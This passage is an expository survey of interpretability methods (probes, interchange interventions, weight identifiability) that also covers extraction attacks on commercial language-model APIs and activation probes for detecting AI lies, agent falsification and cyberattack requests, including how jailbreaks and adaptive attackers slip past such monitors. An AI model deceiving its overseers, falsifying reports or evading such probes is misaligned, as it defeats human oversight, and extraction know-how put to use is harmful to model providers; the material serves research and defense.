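The output is h₁ + h₂, and h₃ isn't connected to anything. A probe can read x + y perfectly from h₁ or h₃.

1. Run the network on a base input, (1, 2, 3). The hidden units are 3, 3 and 3, and the output is 6.
2. Run it on a source input, (4, 5, 6), and record the value h₁ = 9.
3. Run the base input again, but replace h₁ with 9 and let the network finish. The output is now 9 + 3 = 12.
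4. Repeat the last step with h₃. The output stays at 6.

The network therefore uses the sum in h₁ and ignores the one in h₃, a difference that no probe on either unit could detect.

Patching becomes an interchange intervention when researchers compare the result with the prediction of a proposed algorithm. Here the algorithm could be "first calculate S = x + y, then add z". With S taken from the source input and z from the base, the algorithm outputs 9 + 3 = 12, as the patched network did. If h₁ held only x, and the network added y later, patching h₁ would have given 4 + 2 + 3 = 9. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the proportion of base and source pairs for which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction.

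Real networks rarely store a variable in a single unit, so researchers look for a map that converts the network's state into new coordinates, one or more of which correspond to the variable. They swap the values of those coordinates between runs and convert the result back into a state.

### The universality problem returns

This map lets the researcher choose new coordinates for a layer's state. Suppose that a layer merely copies its three inputs, so its state is (x, y, z), and the next layer adds them all at once. We can rewrite the copying layer's state as (x + y, x − y, z) and exchange only the first coordinate. For the same two inputs, x + y becomes 9, while x − y stays at −1 and z at 3. Converting back gives the state (4, 5, 3), and the network outputs 12. The copying layer therefore passes the test for the algorithm that begins with x + y, even though it has not added anything.

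It also passes the test for an algorithm that begins with y + z. In the coordinates (x, y + z, y − z), exchanging the middle coordinate gives y + z = 11 and the state (1, 5, 6), which produces the correct output, 12. Both tests succeed for every pair of inputs, although the layer has calculated neither sum.

The proof by Sutter and colleagues, mentioned earlier, extends this to any network and any algorithm with the same outputs, provided that the map can be arbitrarily complex. Their assumptions are mild:

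- There are at most countably many possible inputs.
- Different inputs lead to different states in every layer.
- The later layers can produce every output from some state that no input causes.
- Each layer has enough units to accommodate the algorithm's variables.

Because every input has its own state, the map can assign to that state the values that the algorithm's variables have for that input. If an interchange produces a combination of values that belongs to no input, the map can send it to an unused state from which the later layers give the answer that the algorithm predicts. With this map, the network matches the algorithm on every interchange, whatever the network computes.

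Their experiments show that this is possible in practice. They gave language models with random weights the task of completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The models couldn't do this task, but a flexible enough trained map still matched them to an algorithm for it with an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100%, so the match must have come from the map.

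An unrestricted map makes nearly any algorithm fit the network, much as an unrestricted probe makes any property decodable. Most researchers restrict the map to linear functions, but their conclusions then depend on the assumption that the network encodes its variables linearly, which interventions alone can't justify.

Even a linear map may mislead, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda argued in 2023 in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* Suppose a network with input x has three hidden units. The first, h₁, equals x but has no connection to the output. The second, h₂, is 0 for every input and has an output weight of 2. The third, h₃, equals x and has an output weight of 1. The output always equals x and comes entirely from h₃.

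Suppose we patch only the average of h₁ and h₂, with a base input of 1 and a source input of 5. This average is 0.5 in the base run and 2.5 in the source run, so the patch adds 2 to both units. The state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5, the same as if x had been changed to 5. But the patch left h₃, the unit that normally determines the output, unchanged. Instead, it used information from h₁, which has no effect on the output, to activate h₂, which is normally 0.

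Makelov and colleagues reported the same effect in language models, in sentence completion and in the recall of facts. Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues (2024) replied that the definition of an illusion was too broad because it would also include some intuitively correct explanations. They attributed the reported cases to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their patches. The three-unit example still shows that a successful patch may not reveal the pathway a network normally uses. The disagreement is about how often this happens in real models and how to recognise it.

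### Underspecification and overdetermination

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two reasons why evidence may fail to single out one explanation. The first is underspecification, where many readouts that rely on different features of the state can fit the same data equally well. This mainly affects probes and other predictive methods. The second is overdetermination, which mainly affects causal methods and occurs when a network has several pathways that could each produce the behaviour alone.

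The second problem is that removing a unit may have no effect even if the network uses it. For example, a network might have one binary input X, two units that copy it (A = X and B = X), and an output that is 1 if either unit is 1. Removing either unit alone has no effect, because the other still produces the right output, so someone who tested them separately might conclude that the network uses neither. Researchers who removed an important component from a language model have seen other parts compensate in this way, and call this the hydra effect.

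The same redundancy makes it hard to identify a circuit, a part of a network that is supposed to account for a behaviour. The usual test is to set everything outside the proposed circuit to zero and see whether the behaviour remains. Here A alone, B alone, and the two together all pass. Preferring the smallest circuit leaves A and B tied. Swapping them changes nothing in the network, so no general preference for simplicity can break the tie.

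Further interventions can distinguish the candidate circuits. When X is 0, setting B to 1 makes the network output 1, but the circuit that contains only A predicts 0. The circuit that contains only B fails in the same way when A is set to 1. Of the candidates, only the circuit with both units predicts every result correctly, so the extra interventions make the explanation identifiable in this example.

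In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) looked systematically for such ambiguity in networks trained on simple logical functions. The networks were small enough that the researchers could list every candidate explanation. Several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. When the researchers started from possible algorithms instead, they found that several algorithms fitted one network, and one algorithm fitted different parts of it. Many incompatible circuits remained even after they selected for both accuracy and small size, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out. Because the networks were tiny, the results don't show how common the problem is in large models, where nobody can list all the candidates.

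One proposed remedy for underspecification is to restrict the permitted explanations, for example by limiting the complexity of a probe. For overdetermination, researchers can test the network with more interventions. If at least one explanation predicts the result of every intervention exactly, adding interventions can only reduce the number of explanations that fit. But in a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the candidates. When several still fit, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all of them instead of choosing one.

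Causal methods that use a flexible map suffer from underspecification, as predictive methods do. In the example of the layer that copies x, y and z, both algorithms pass every interchange intervention, so running more would not help. Requiring each variable to occupy a single unit would rule out both algorithms at that layer, because patching any one unit gives an output of 9, whereas both predict 12.

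## Can a network's outputs alone determine its internals?

Someone who sees only a network's inputs and final outputs has much less information than someone who can train probes on its states. The universality theorem establishes that for every target, some machine comes close to it. It doesn't address whether behaviour determines the mechanism, so it leaves open whether an observer could infer the mechanism from inputs and outputs. For some kinds of network, mathematicians have proved that exact behaviour determines the weights almost completely.

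### Many reservoirs for one filter

Universality implies that different machines can produce nearly the same outputs. If two classes of reservoir are both universal, each contains a machine within ε of any given target, so the outputs of those two machines never differ by more than 2ε, though the machines may have little else in common. Li, Fong and Tiňo (2023), in *Simple Cycle Reservoirs are Universal*, proved universality for an extremely simple design in which linear units form a ring, every connection in the ring has the same weight, and every input weight is 1, −1, i or −i. Given any linear reservoir with fading memory and a continuous readout, even one with random connections, their proof constructs a ring that matches its outputs as closely as desired, though the ring may need more units.

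Li and colleagues call two systems equivalent if they give the same outputs for every input. Their stricter relation, isomorphism, also requires a one-to-one match between the two systems' states that preserves how the states change and the readout's output for each state. In terms that Grigoryeva and Ortega take from systems theory, equivalent systems share an external representation, the filter, while isomorphic ones also share an internal representation, the state equations. Observing outputs can at best establish equivalence, so outputs determine a network's internals only when equivalence implies isomorphism.

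### A linear system with two states

For linear systems, the answer comes from realisation theory, a branch of control engineering that Rudolf Kalman founded in the 1960s. Take the system

x(t) = Ax(t − 1) + Bu(t), y(t) = Cx(t),

which starts from x = 0. As Albertini and Sontag, in *For Neural Networks, Function Determines Form*, state the classical result, two such systems with the same outputs for every input differ only by a change of coordinates, except in degenerate cases. There is an invertible matrix T that turns the matrices of one system, A, B and C, into those of the other, T⁻¹AT, T⁻¹B and CT.

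The reservoir with two units from the discussion of autoregression makes a good example. Let its output be the sum of the two units:

x₁(t) = ½x₁(t − 1) + u(t), x₂(t) = ¼x₂(t − 1) + u(t), y(t) = x₁(t) + x₂(t).

A single input of 1, followed by zeros, produces the outputs 2, 0.75, 0.3125, 0.140625 and so on. Because the system is linear, this one response determines its output for every other input.

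An observer who knows that the system is linear and has two states can find the decay rates from these four numbers alone. In such a system, each output is a fixed linear combination of the previous two, so 0.3125 = 0.75a + 2b and 0.140625 = 0.3125a + 0.75b. The solution is a = ¾ and b = −⅛, and the decay rates are the roots of z² = ¾z − ⅛, which are ½ and ¼.

The outputs don't reveal the wiring, however. Let s = x₁ + x₂ and d = x₁ − x₂. The same system in these coordinates is

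s(t) = ⅜s(t − 1) + ⅛d(t − 1) + 2u(t), d(t) = ⅛s(t − 1) + ⅜d(t − 1), y(t) = s(t).

Suppose someone builds both versions as circuits. In the first, x₁ and x₂ don't affect each other, and both receive the input and feed the output. In the second, s and d affect each other, but only s receives the input and feeds the output. Both circuits respond to a single input of 1 with 2, 0.75, 0.3125 and so on, and no experiment on inputs and outputs can distinguish them. Comparing what linear probes can decode from the two whole states wouldn't distinguish them either, because each state is an invertible linear function of the other. One would have to examine the individual units or their connections.

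The degenerate cases are those in which the system isn't minimal, meaning that a system with fewer states has the same outputs. Suppose the output is x₁ alone. The unit x₂ still responds to the input, but it affects neither x₁ nor the output, so it could decay at any rate, or be missing, without changing the response of 1, ½, ¼ and so on. A probe with access to the states could easily read x₂, which no observer of the outputs could detect, although the network doesn't use it.

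A system can also fail to be minimal even when every unit reaches the output. If both units decay at the rate ½, they always have the same value, and their sum equals the output of one unit with twice the weight.

### When behaviour fixes the weights

Nonlinear units remove most of this freedom. Albertini and Sontag studied recurrent networks such as

dx/dt = −x + σ(Ax + Bu), y = Cx,

where σ applies a nonlinear function such as tanh to each unit. They proved that if two of these networks start at x = 0 and give the same outputs for every input, they have the same number of units and the same weights, apart from the order of the units and the signs of some of them. Flipping a unit's sign means reversing all its incoming and outgoing weights, which changes nothing because tanh(−x) = −tanh(x). The theorem excludes some exceptional weights, but these satisfy particular polynomial equations,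 so weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution avoid them with probability one.

The change from x₁ and x₂ to s and d no longer works because tanh(x₁ + x₂) isn't equal to tanh(x₁) + tanh(x₂), so the new equations wouldn't describe a network of tanh units. With n units, there are 2ⁿ·n! combinations of order and sign, or eight for two units, whereas a linear system has infinitely many changes of coordinates.

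A single unit shows how outputs can determine weights. Suppose the output depends on the input u through c·σ(bu), where b is the input weight and c the output weight. If σ were linear, only the product cb would matter, so b = 1, c = 2 would give the same outputs as b = 2, c = 1. If σ is tanh, the first derivative of the response at u = 0 still gives cb, but the third derivative is proportional to cb³. Their ratio gives b², which together with cb determines both weights up to a shared sign.

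Albertini and Sontag proved a discrete-time version in *Identifiability of Discrete-Time Neural Networks*, and it applies to many reservoirs. An echo state network with tanh units and no constant terms has the required form. If its random weights come from a continuous distribution and no readout weight is zero, it meets the theorem's conditions with probability one. The exact outputs of such a reservoir with its trained readout, over all input sequences, therefore determine all its random connections, up to the order and sign of the units.

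This is consistent with universality. Echo state networks with quite different weights can all stay within ε of the same target, but their outputs must differ slightly for some input unless the networks differ only in the order and signs of their units.

Units with no path to the output can't be detected from it in nonlinear networks either. In *Uniqueness of Weights for Recurrent Nets*, Albertini and Sontag give a procedure for finding these units when the connections are known. It starts with the units that feed the output directly, adds the units that feed those, and continues until there are no more to add. Any unit left over can be deleted without changing the output.

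Héctor Sussmann proved a similar theorem in 1992 for minimal feedforward networks with one hidden layer of tanh units. *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net from Its Output* extends this to several layers and explains why some weights need to be excluded. In one of its counterexamples, the output depends on two weights only through their sum, so it can't determine them individually. To rule out such cases, the paper requires, among other conditions, that the units in a layer have thresholds of different sizes and that certain ratios of weights aren't simple fractions.

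### Finding the kinks in a ReLU network

These theorems establish that the weights are unique but don't give a practical way to find them. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (Rolnick and Körding, 2019) gives a method for networks of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged. The output can't determine a unit's scale, because multiplying its incoming weights and threshold by any positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the function unchanged. For example, 2·ReLU(3x − 6) and 6·ReLU(x − 2) are the same function, with a kink at x = 2 and a slope of 6 after it. Both features are visible in the output, but they don't determine which of the two sets of weights produced it.

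With several inputs, each unit in the first layer switches on along a flat boundary, such as a line for two inputs or a plane for three. The equation of this boundary gives the unit's incoming weights up to scale. The boundary of a unit in a later layer bends wherever it crosses an earlier unit's boundary, because the earlier unit starts or stops contributing there. The size of the bend gives the weight between the two units.

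The algorithm queries the network along random lines, searches each line for kinks, fits a flat boundary through each kink and checks whether the boundary continues straight. It doesn't need to know the number of layers or units in advance. Rolnick and Körding tested it on trained and untrained networks. They recovered, to very high accuracy, the first layer of networks with two, three and four layers, and nearly all of the second layer of two-layer networks. The networks were small, with only ten units in most layers.

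Some weights were missing because slight changes to them don't affect the output. This is true of the weight between two units that are never active at the same time. Networks with such weights aren't vanishingly rare, unlike the exceptions in the theorems about tanh.

| Network | What exact outputs leave undetermined | Conditions on the network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | any invertible change of coordinates | minimal |
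| Recurrent, with tanh units | order and signs of the units | known form of equation, starting state of zero, no exceptional weights |
| Feedforward, with ReLU units | order and scale of the units | fully connected, every kink visible in the output, boundaries of connected units cross |

### Why approximate agreement is not enough

All these uniqueness theorems assume exact outputs for every possible input. A finite number of queries can be enough, as with the four numbers in the linear example, but only if the observer already knows enough about the system and the outputs are exact.

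Small measurement errors can hide even the number of states. The system with decay rates of ½ and ¼ responds to a single input with 2, 0.75, 0.3125, 0.140625 and so on. A system with one state, a decay rate of 0.4 and the same initial output responds with 2, 0.8, 0.32, 0.128 and so on. The two responses never differ by more than 0.05, so an observer with measurement errors of that size can't tell from this test whether the system has one state or two.

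A narrow range of inputs causes a similar problem. At an input of 0.1, the tanh unit outputs 0.1993 with b = 1 and c = 2, and 0.1974 with b = 2 and c = 1. At an input of 3, the outputs are 1.99 and 1.00. The theorem guarantees that the two responses differ at some input, but an observer who tried only small inputs and couldn't measure a difference of 0.002 would be unable to tell them apart.

Even exact measurements of a network's outputs will miss a unit if none of the sampled inputs activate it. For example, adding the unit ReLU(x − 100) to a network with a single input x leaves its output unchanged for every x up to 100, so a million measurements below 100 would not reveal it.

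*Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (Huang, Singh and colleagues, 2024) reports that recurrent networks trained on the same task can perform it about equally well and still differ strikingly. According to a summary by the Kempner Institute, the study compared the networks' responses to unfamiliar inputs, the paths of their internal states over time and their recurrent weights. The comparison of weights allowed for units in a different order, so relabelling the units couldn't count as a difference. Similar scores on a task are a much weaker condition than equal outputs for every input, and no uniqueness theorem applies to them.

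### What outputs have revealed about language models

Companies usually let customers use their language models only through an API, which accepts text and returns the model's output. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that this output could reveal the width and final layer of a commercial model.

The final layer multiplies a state g, a list of h numbers, by a matrix W to give one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and h is 2,048, every list of 100,000 logits is a weighted sum of the 2,048 columns of W. After 2,048 sufficiently different prompts, the logits for any new prompt are a weighted sum of those already collected. The number of independent lists therefore equals h, and the lists also determine W up to multiplication by an unknown h × h matrix G.

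OpenAI's API returned only the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens, but it let users raise the scores of tokens they chose. Carlini and colleagues pushed four tokens at a time into the top five and compared each with a fixed reference token until they had recovered all the logits. For under $20, they recovered the final layers of two older models, ada and babbage, which have widths of 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the widths of two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo. OpenAI confirmed these widths but asked them not to publish the numbers.

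The unknown matrix G is a change of coordinates like the one in the linear example. Replacing W with WG and g with G⁻¹g leaves every logit the same. An observer with all the logits can still recover the final state up to an invertible matrix, and a linear probe can absorb that matrix into its weights. Someone with only the outputs could therefore train the same linear probes on the last layer as someone with access to the states.

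Like the theorems, the method detects only what reaches the output. For GPT-2 Small, whose nominal width is 768, it returned 757, because the model's final states effectively occupy only 757 dimensions. A provider could also deliberately mislead an observer. Carlini and colleagues made the same model look 1,024 dimensions wide by adding columns to W and feeding them random noise too weak to noticeably affect its predictions.

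OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response. Most commercial providers now reveal only the log-probability of each token the model produces, according to *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Ellis and colleagues worked around this with prompts made of strange character sequences, which make the next token so unpredictable that repeated sampling produces a wide range of tokens. They kept the tokens that had appeared for every prompt and analysed their log-probabilities much as Carlini and colleagues had. Across 32 open models, their estimates of the width were off by 23% on average and exactly right for four. The method needs more than 200 billion tokens for a model with billions of parameters. To estimate the number of layers and parameters, they also had to measure how quickly the model responded, which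 is information beyond its outputs.

### Below the last layer

Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their attack past one layer. In *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, Khilar (2026) argues that the obstacle is that different internals can produce the same outputs, rather than a missing technique. In Khilar's toy model, the state has 64 dimensions, but the inputs vary in only eight of them. A layer of 32 tanh units reads this state through 2,048 weights. The outputs leave 1,792 degrees of freedom in these weights (87.5%) undetermined, because no input varies in the other 56 directions. The outputs also don't determine the layer's width, since adding two units that cancel each other out leaves every output unchanged.

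The argument is sound for the toy model, but the 87.5% figure isn't an estimate for real models, whose inputs may vary in many more directions. The cancelling units would also violate minimality, which every uniqueness theorem assumes in some form.

An observer who can choose the internal vectors that represent tokens, and not just the tokens, can recover much more. Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Learning Attention with Queries*, studied a model with a single attention head, which outputs a weighted average of the numbers xᵢ·v for the vectors xᵢ in a sequence. A matrix M determines the weights. If the sequence has only one vector x, its weight is 1 and the output is x·v, so d such queries reveal v if the vectors have d components. Once v is known, the output for a sequence of two vectors reveals their weights, and undoing the softmax gives a linear equation in the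 entries of M. Another d² queries therefore reveal M. With 64 components, 4,160 exact queries recover all 4,160 unknown numbers, provided v isn't zero.

Bhattamishra and colleagues also proved that outputs don't always determine the parameters when there are several heads. For example, if two heads always divide their attention in the same way, the output depends only on the sum of their contributions.

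*Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision* (Zheng, Chen and Dong, December 2026) describes an attack that recovered a complete transformer block, with eight attention heads, a feed-forward network, normalisation and residual connections. The largest block had just over a million parameters, and recovering it took fewer than 0.5 queries per parameter, which was possible because each query returned 256 numbers. On new inputs, the copy's outputs were within 1% of the original's, even when the original used 16-bit arithmetic.

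Zheng and colleagues didn't try to recover each head's query and key matrices, Q and K, separately, because only a product of the two affects the output and infinitely many pairs would produce the same output. The researchers knew the block's architecture and dimensions, chose its input vectors freely and used synthetic weights, while customers of a commercial model can send only tokens and see outputs from a long stack of such blocks.

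### From weights to an explanation

The theorems show that outputs can sometimes determine a network's internals, up to symmetries that don't affect behaviour. When the theorems' conditions hold, an observer of outputs could obtain a working copy of the network, then train probes on its states or patch states from one run into another. But interpretability researchers already have the weights of the networks they study, such as BERT, Pythia and Gemma, and they still had difficulties with probes, interventions and sparse autoencoders.

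Running a copy of a network's weights can also reproduce behaviour that nobody understands, without explaining it. Predicting that behaviour by reading the weights is harder. *Weight Oracles* (2026) trained a language model with 3 billion parameters to predict what a small transformer would do, given the transformer's weights. The model learned some elementary steps, but on one task its accuracy stayed at 45%, about what a classifier could reach while ignoring the weights of the relevant layer. The paper attributes the failure to the difficulty of combining many operations, not to lack of access. The result concerns one fairly small model, and larger ones may do better.

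Sometimes a network's weights are enough to build an explanation, as with the reservoirs that Kim and Bassett programmed. But Méloux and colleagues found several incompatible explanations even for tiny networks whose every weight they knew.

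## When is a readout enough?

Many uses of a network don't require explaining how it works. An engineer whose reservoir forecasts demand on a power grid can check the forecasts against actual demand without knowing what any unit does. Someone who wants an alarm when a language model lies, or when a user asks it for help with a cyberattack, is in much the same position.

A test on held-out examples can justify such an alarm without any theory of the network. Suppose the n test examples are independent and come from the same distribution as the cases where the probe will be used. By Hoeffding's inequality, the error rate on the test differs from the true error rate by at most √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)), with probability at least 1 − δ. For 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the margin is 1.4 percentage points. This guarantee holds for any network and any probe chosen before the test, whether or not the network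 uses the property, but it no longer applies if the distribution of inputs changes.

Probes also have practical advantages over reading a model's text. The network has already computed its activations, so a probe adds little computation. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) notes that a probe can score every token as the model writes it and raise an alarm mid-answer. Some lies also can't be detected from the text alone, such as "I don't know" from a model that does know the answer.

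### Detecting lies

In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, trained linear probes to detect deception, using pairs in which a model produced the same statement twice, once when told to be honest and once when told to deceive. Such detectors are usually scored by AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random lie above a random honest answer, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), the Apollo probe scored 0.964 on role-playing scenarios with Llama-3.3-70B.

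The same paper's five probes, trained on similar pairs, scored between 0.948 and 1.000 on familiar data, but the best of them reached only 0.706 on the role-playing set. The paper suggests the difference in model size may explain the gap to Apollo's result. On another unfamiliar set, four of the five probes scored above 0.95. In that set, as in the training data, honest and deceptive examples had identical answers and differed only in the instructions before them. The probes may therefore have learned to detect an instruction to deceive, which is of little help when the deception is in the answer itself.

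In 2025, Kretschmar and colleagues built a larger test, Liars' Bench, from 72,863 lies and honest answers that four open models had produced. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on each of six data sets, five from Liars' Bench for Llama-3.3-70B and one of instruction pairs. The probes had an average AUROC of 0.983 on their own data set and 0.732 on the other five. In six of the 30 tests on another data set, the probe did worse than chance.

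A high AUROC doesn't guarantee a usable alarm, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If honest answers in some setting score between 1 and 2 and lies between 3 and 4, the AUROC is 1, but an alarm that goes off at 5 catches none of the lies. Similarly, on one of the benchmark's data sets, a probe with an AUROC of 0.936 flagged none of the 139 lies at a threshold chosen to flag 1% of ordinary conversations. Al Zami and colleagues also set thresholds separately for each data set, so that each detector flagged 1% of that set's honest answers. None of the six detectors they compared this way caught more than 47% of the lies on average.

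*AgentDecept* (2026) reports a similar gap for AI agents that use tools. Its probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught only 56.8% of cases when false alarms were limited to 2%, and 18.9% when they were limited to 1%. The agents ran on Google's Gemini, but the activations came from another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed records of the agents' actions, so the probe can't have read Gemini's internal state. An auditor may still find it useful for detecting falsification in transcripts, but it doesn't show how Gemini came to falsify anything.

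### Tracking a correlate

Probes can fail on new data because many different readouts fit the old data. Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, trained linear probes that distinguished deceptive arguments from honest ones with over 90% accuracy in the best cases. They then removed directions one at a time, as in amnesic probing, and found between 20 and nearly 100 that encoded deception, depending on the model. Accuracy on the training distribution is little guide to which of these directions would work on other data.

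The philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann argue that a probe that supposedly detects what a language model believes may instead track some other property that coincides with truth in the training data. This is one of their central criticisms of such probes. For example, the training data might include "Paris is the capital of France" but not "Paris is not the capital of France". Let a be +1 if the city and the country belong together and −1 if they don't, and let n be +1 for sentences without "not" and −1 for sentences with it. A sentence is true when a·n = 1. If no training sentence contains "not", a probe that reads only a will be right on all the training sentences but wrong on every sentence with "not".

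Training on both kinds of sentence makes the probe a better detector and better evidence about the network. The probe can no longer succeed by reading a alone, and since a linear readout can't multiply a by n, its success would mean that the network's state already contained something equivalent to the product. But the probe could still be reading some other property that goes along with truth in the new training set.

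Al Zami and colleagues found a correlate of this kind in Liars' Bench. In one data set, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question, although earlier tests showed that it knew. Of Llama's 139 lies there, 125 were denials of knowledge, so checking whether a reply denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916 without using any activations. They built one detector by taking the model's average state while it played characters who hide what they know and subtracting its average state while it played honest ones. This detector responded to the wording of the denials, flagging 88% of the lies but also 95% of the honest denials.

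They therefore compared only replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer", of which 78 were lies and 112 were honest. On these replies, their three main role-play detectors had AUROCs of 0.71–0.72, within the range that covered 95% of random directions, which reached up to 0.733. They found a better direction by putting the same scripted denial after 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded private details, and taking the difference between the average states for the two sets. This direction scored 0.793 on Llama and 0.840 on Mistral, above the random range for both. It was only just above the range on Qwen and did not exceed it on Gemma, where there were only 34 lies to test it on.

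The result for Llama and Mistral is a good argument for readouts, because no one could tell the lies from the honest denials by their wording. It isn't conclusive, because the lies and the denials answered different questions, and the direction may partly reflect the topic.

A probe can score below chance when a correlate it relies on is reversed. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested probes on five types of truth. Probes trained on any one type worked well on the others, but a probe trained on what the paper calls expectation-inverted lying had an AUROC of about 0.28. Reversing its scores would give about 0.72, so the state did contain relevant information, but knowing to reverse them would require labelled examples from the new setting. The paper also notes that poor transfer doesn't rule out a general direction for truth, because training may have found a different direction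 that was good enough for the data.

### Probes in Gemini

Google DeepMind uses probes in its public Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe the research behind these probes in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They trained the probes on short prompts and conversations of several turns. Some were attacks and others were harmless, including legitimate security questions that resemble attacks. They also tested the probes on kinds of input that were absent from training, such as prompts with hundreds of thousands of tokens of code, and jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's safeguards.

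The table compares a linear probe that averages its scores over all tokens, the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected, and Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, instructed to classify the prompt. All figures are percentages.

| Test | Averaging linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary short prompts | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| False alarms on harmless security questions | 11.4 | 6.7 | 14.1 |
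| False alarms on ordinary long prompts | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Missed short attacks | 13.7 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Missed attacks over several turns | 63.3 | 26.3 | 13.5 |
| Missed attacks in long prompts | 99.1 | 3.0 | 6.1 |
| Missed known jailbreaks | 70.5 | 2.4 | 8.7 |
| Missed attacks rewritten as stories | 47.6 | 42.5 | 20.7 |

Averaging explains the collapse on long prompts. Suppose each token of a harmful request scores 3 and every other token scores −1. A request of 100 tokens in a prompt of 900,000 then raises the average only from −1 to about −0.9996. The selected probe takes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and keeps the highest, so the request still scores 3. But a long prompt has more windows in which a false alarm can occur. A simpler linear probe that kept its highest running average missed only 1.7% of the attacks in long prompts but also flagged 13.6% of ordinary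 long prompts.

The researchers fixed a failure under new conditions without learning anything about how Gemini represents cyberattacks. They needed to understand the probe and how its inputs in use would differ from its training inputs.

Even a low false-alarm rate can be too high when attacks are rare. If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, a million prompts contain 100 attacks. At the rates for short prompts, the selected probe would catch about 91 of them and raise about 7,000 false alarms, so only about 1% of its alarms would be real. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend letting the probe decide the clear cases and passing the uncertain ones to a language model. With about 8% of prompts passed to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination had a lower error than either alone, although the error bars were wide. The probes offered little protection against attackers who adapt to them. Such attackers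 deliberately change the distribution of inputs, and a test on held-out data can't cover that change.

### Readouts that answer in words

A probe normally answers one fixed question. In 2024, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced LatentQA, in which a language model receives another model's activations and answers arbitrary questions about them. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained such models on about a million examples. The tasks included answering questions about hidden instructions, classifying texts, and predicting the words before or after those that produced the activations.

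The question to an oracle contains placeholder tokens, one for each activation vector. If h is the oracle's own state at a placeholder after its second layer, and v is the vector from the model under study, the state becomes

h′ = h + ‖h‖·v/‖v‖.

The inserted vector thus has the same length as the oracle's own state, and the oracle continues as usual from there.

An oracle is in effect a probe with billions of parameters and its own knowledge of the world, so the worry about unrestricted probes applies to it too. It could recover the input text from the activations and answer from the text, which researchers call text inversion.

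In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) used simple factual questions, such as which currency a country uses, to test models that describe activations. A Llama model trained on LatentQA answered 64% correctly from activations. An ordinary Llama given only the input text and the question also answered 64% correctly. The researchers then trained a separate model to reconstruct the text from the activations, and answers based on these imperfect reconstructions were also 64% correct. So these questions can't show whether a model that describes activations draws on anything beyond the input.

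The researchers then trained a target model on biographies of invented people and used prompts that didn't contain the answers. When the people's attributes matched the stereotypes of their names, the LatentQA model identified 72% of their countries. This fell to 3% when the researchers shuffled the attributes, and to zero when they made up the countries as well. In the reverse experiment, they gave the invented facts to the describing model but not to the target. The describing model answered between 12% and 45% of the questions correctly, depending on the attribute. Those answers came from the readout, since a faithful description of the target would have scored zero.

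Karvonen and colleagues repeated the test with shuffled attributes. Their oracles answered about 14% of the questions correctly on three open models, compared with 5% without oracle training. On Claude Haiku 3.5, they answered 35% correctly. Karvonen and colleagues argue that the test is harder than it looks, because the target models themselves could answer open questions about these people but scored close to chance on yes-or-no versions. The models may not have firmly encoded the information.

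Karvonen and colleagues also have better evidence from models that had learned to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The word wasn't in the prompt, and the oracle had been trained only on the original model, which didn't have the secret. The oracle still named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method, so at least part of its success must come from the activations. This doesn't make any single answer trustworthy, and they acknowledge that oracles often guess wrong without indicating uncertainty and don't reveal any mechanism.

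Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, found that part of the criticism was due to how people had scored the oracles. When detecting flattery in a model's reasoning, one oracle was right only half the time because it tended to answer "No". But the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No" separated the cases with an AUROC of 0.83. When asked why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning, an oracle given activations from the last 50 tokens did better than the original model given the full text.

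Invented answers remain common, but repeated sampling can filter out many of them. On the secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When Bauer and colleagues sampled ten answers and kept only cases where at least eight agreed, precision rose to 94.3%, but this discarded four fifths of the cases. They also trained oracles further on specific classification tasks, where the oracles did no better than simple linear probes. The more powerful readout may therefore have no advantage for a narrow question with labelled data.

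### Descriptions that reconstruct the state

Training an oracle requires questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues avoid this requirement in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026) by training two language models together. One turns an activation h into a description z, and the other turns z back into an activation R(z). Training reduces the average of ‖h − R(z)‖², and the finished systems recovered 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

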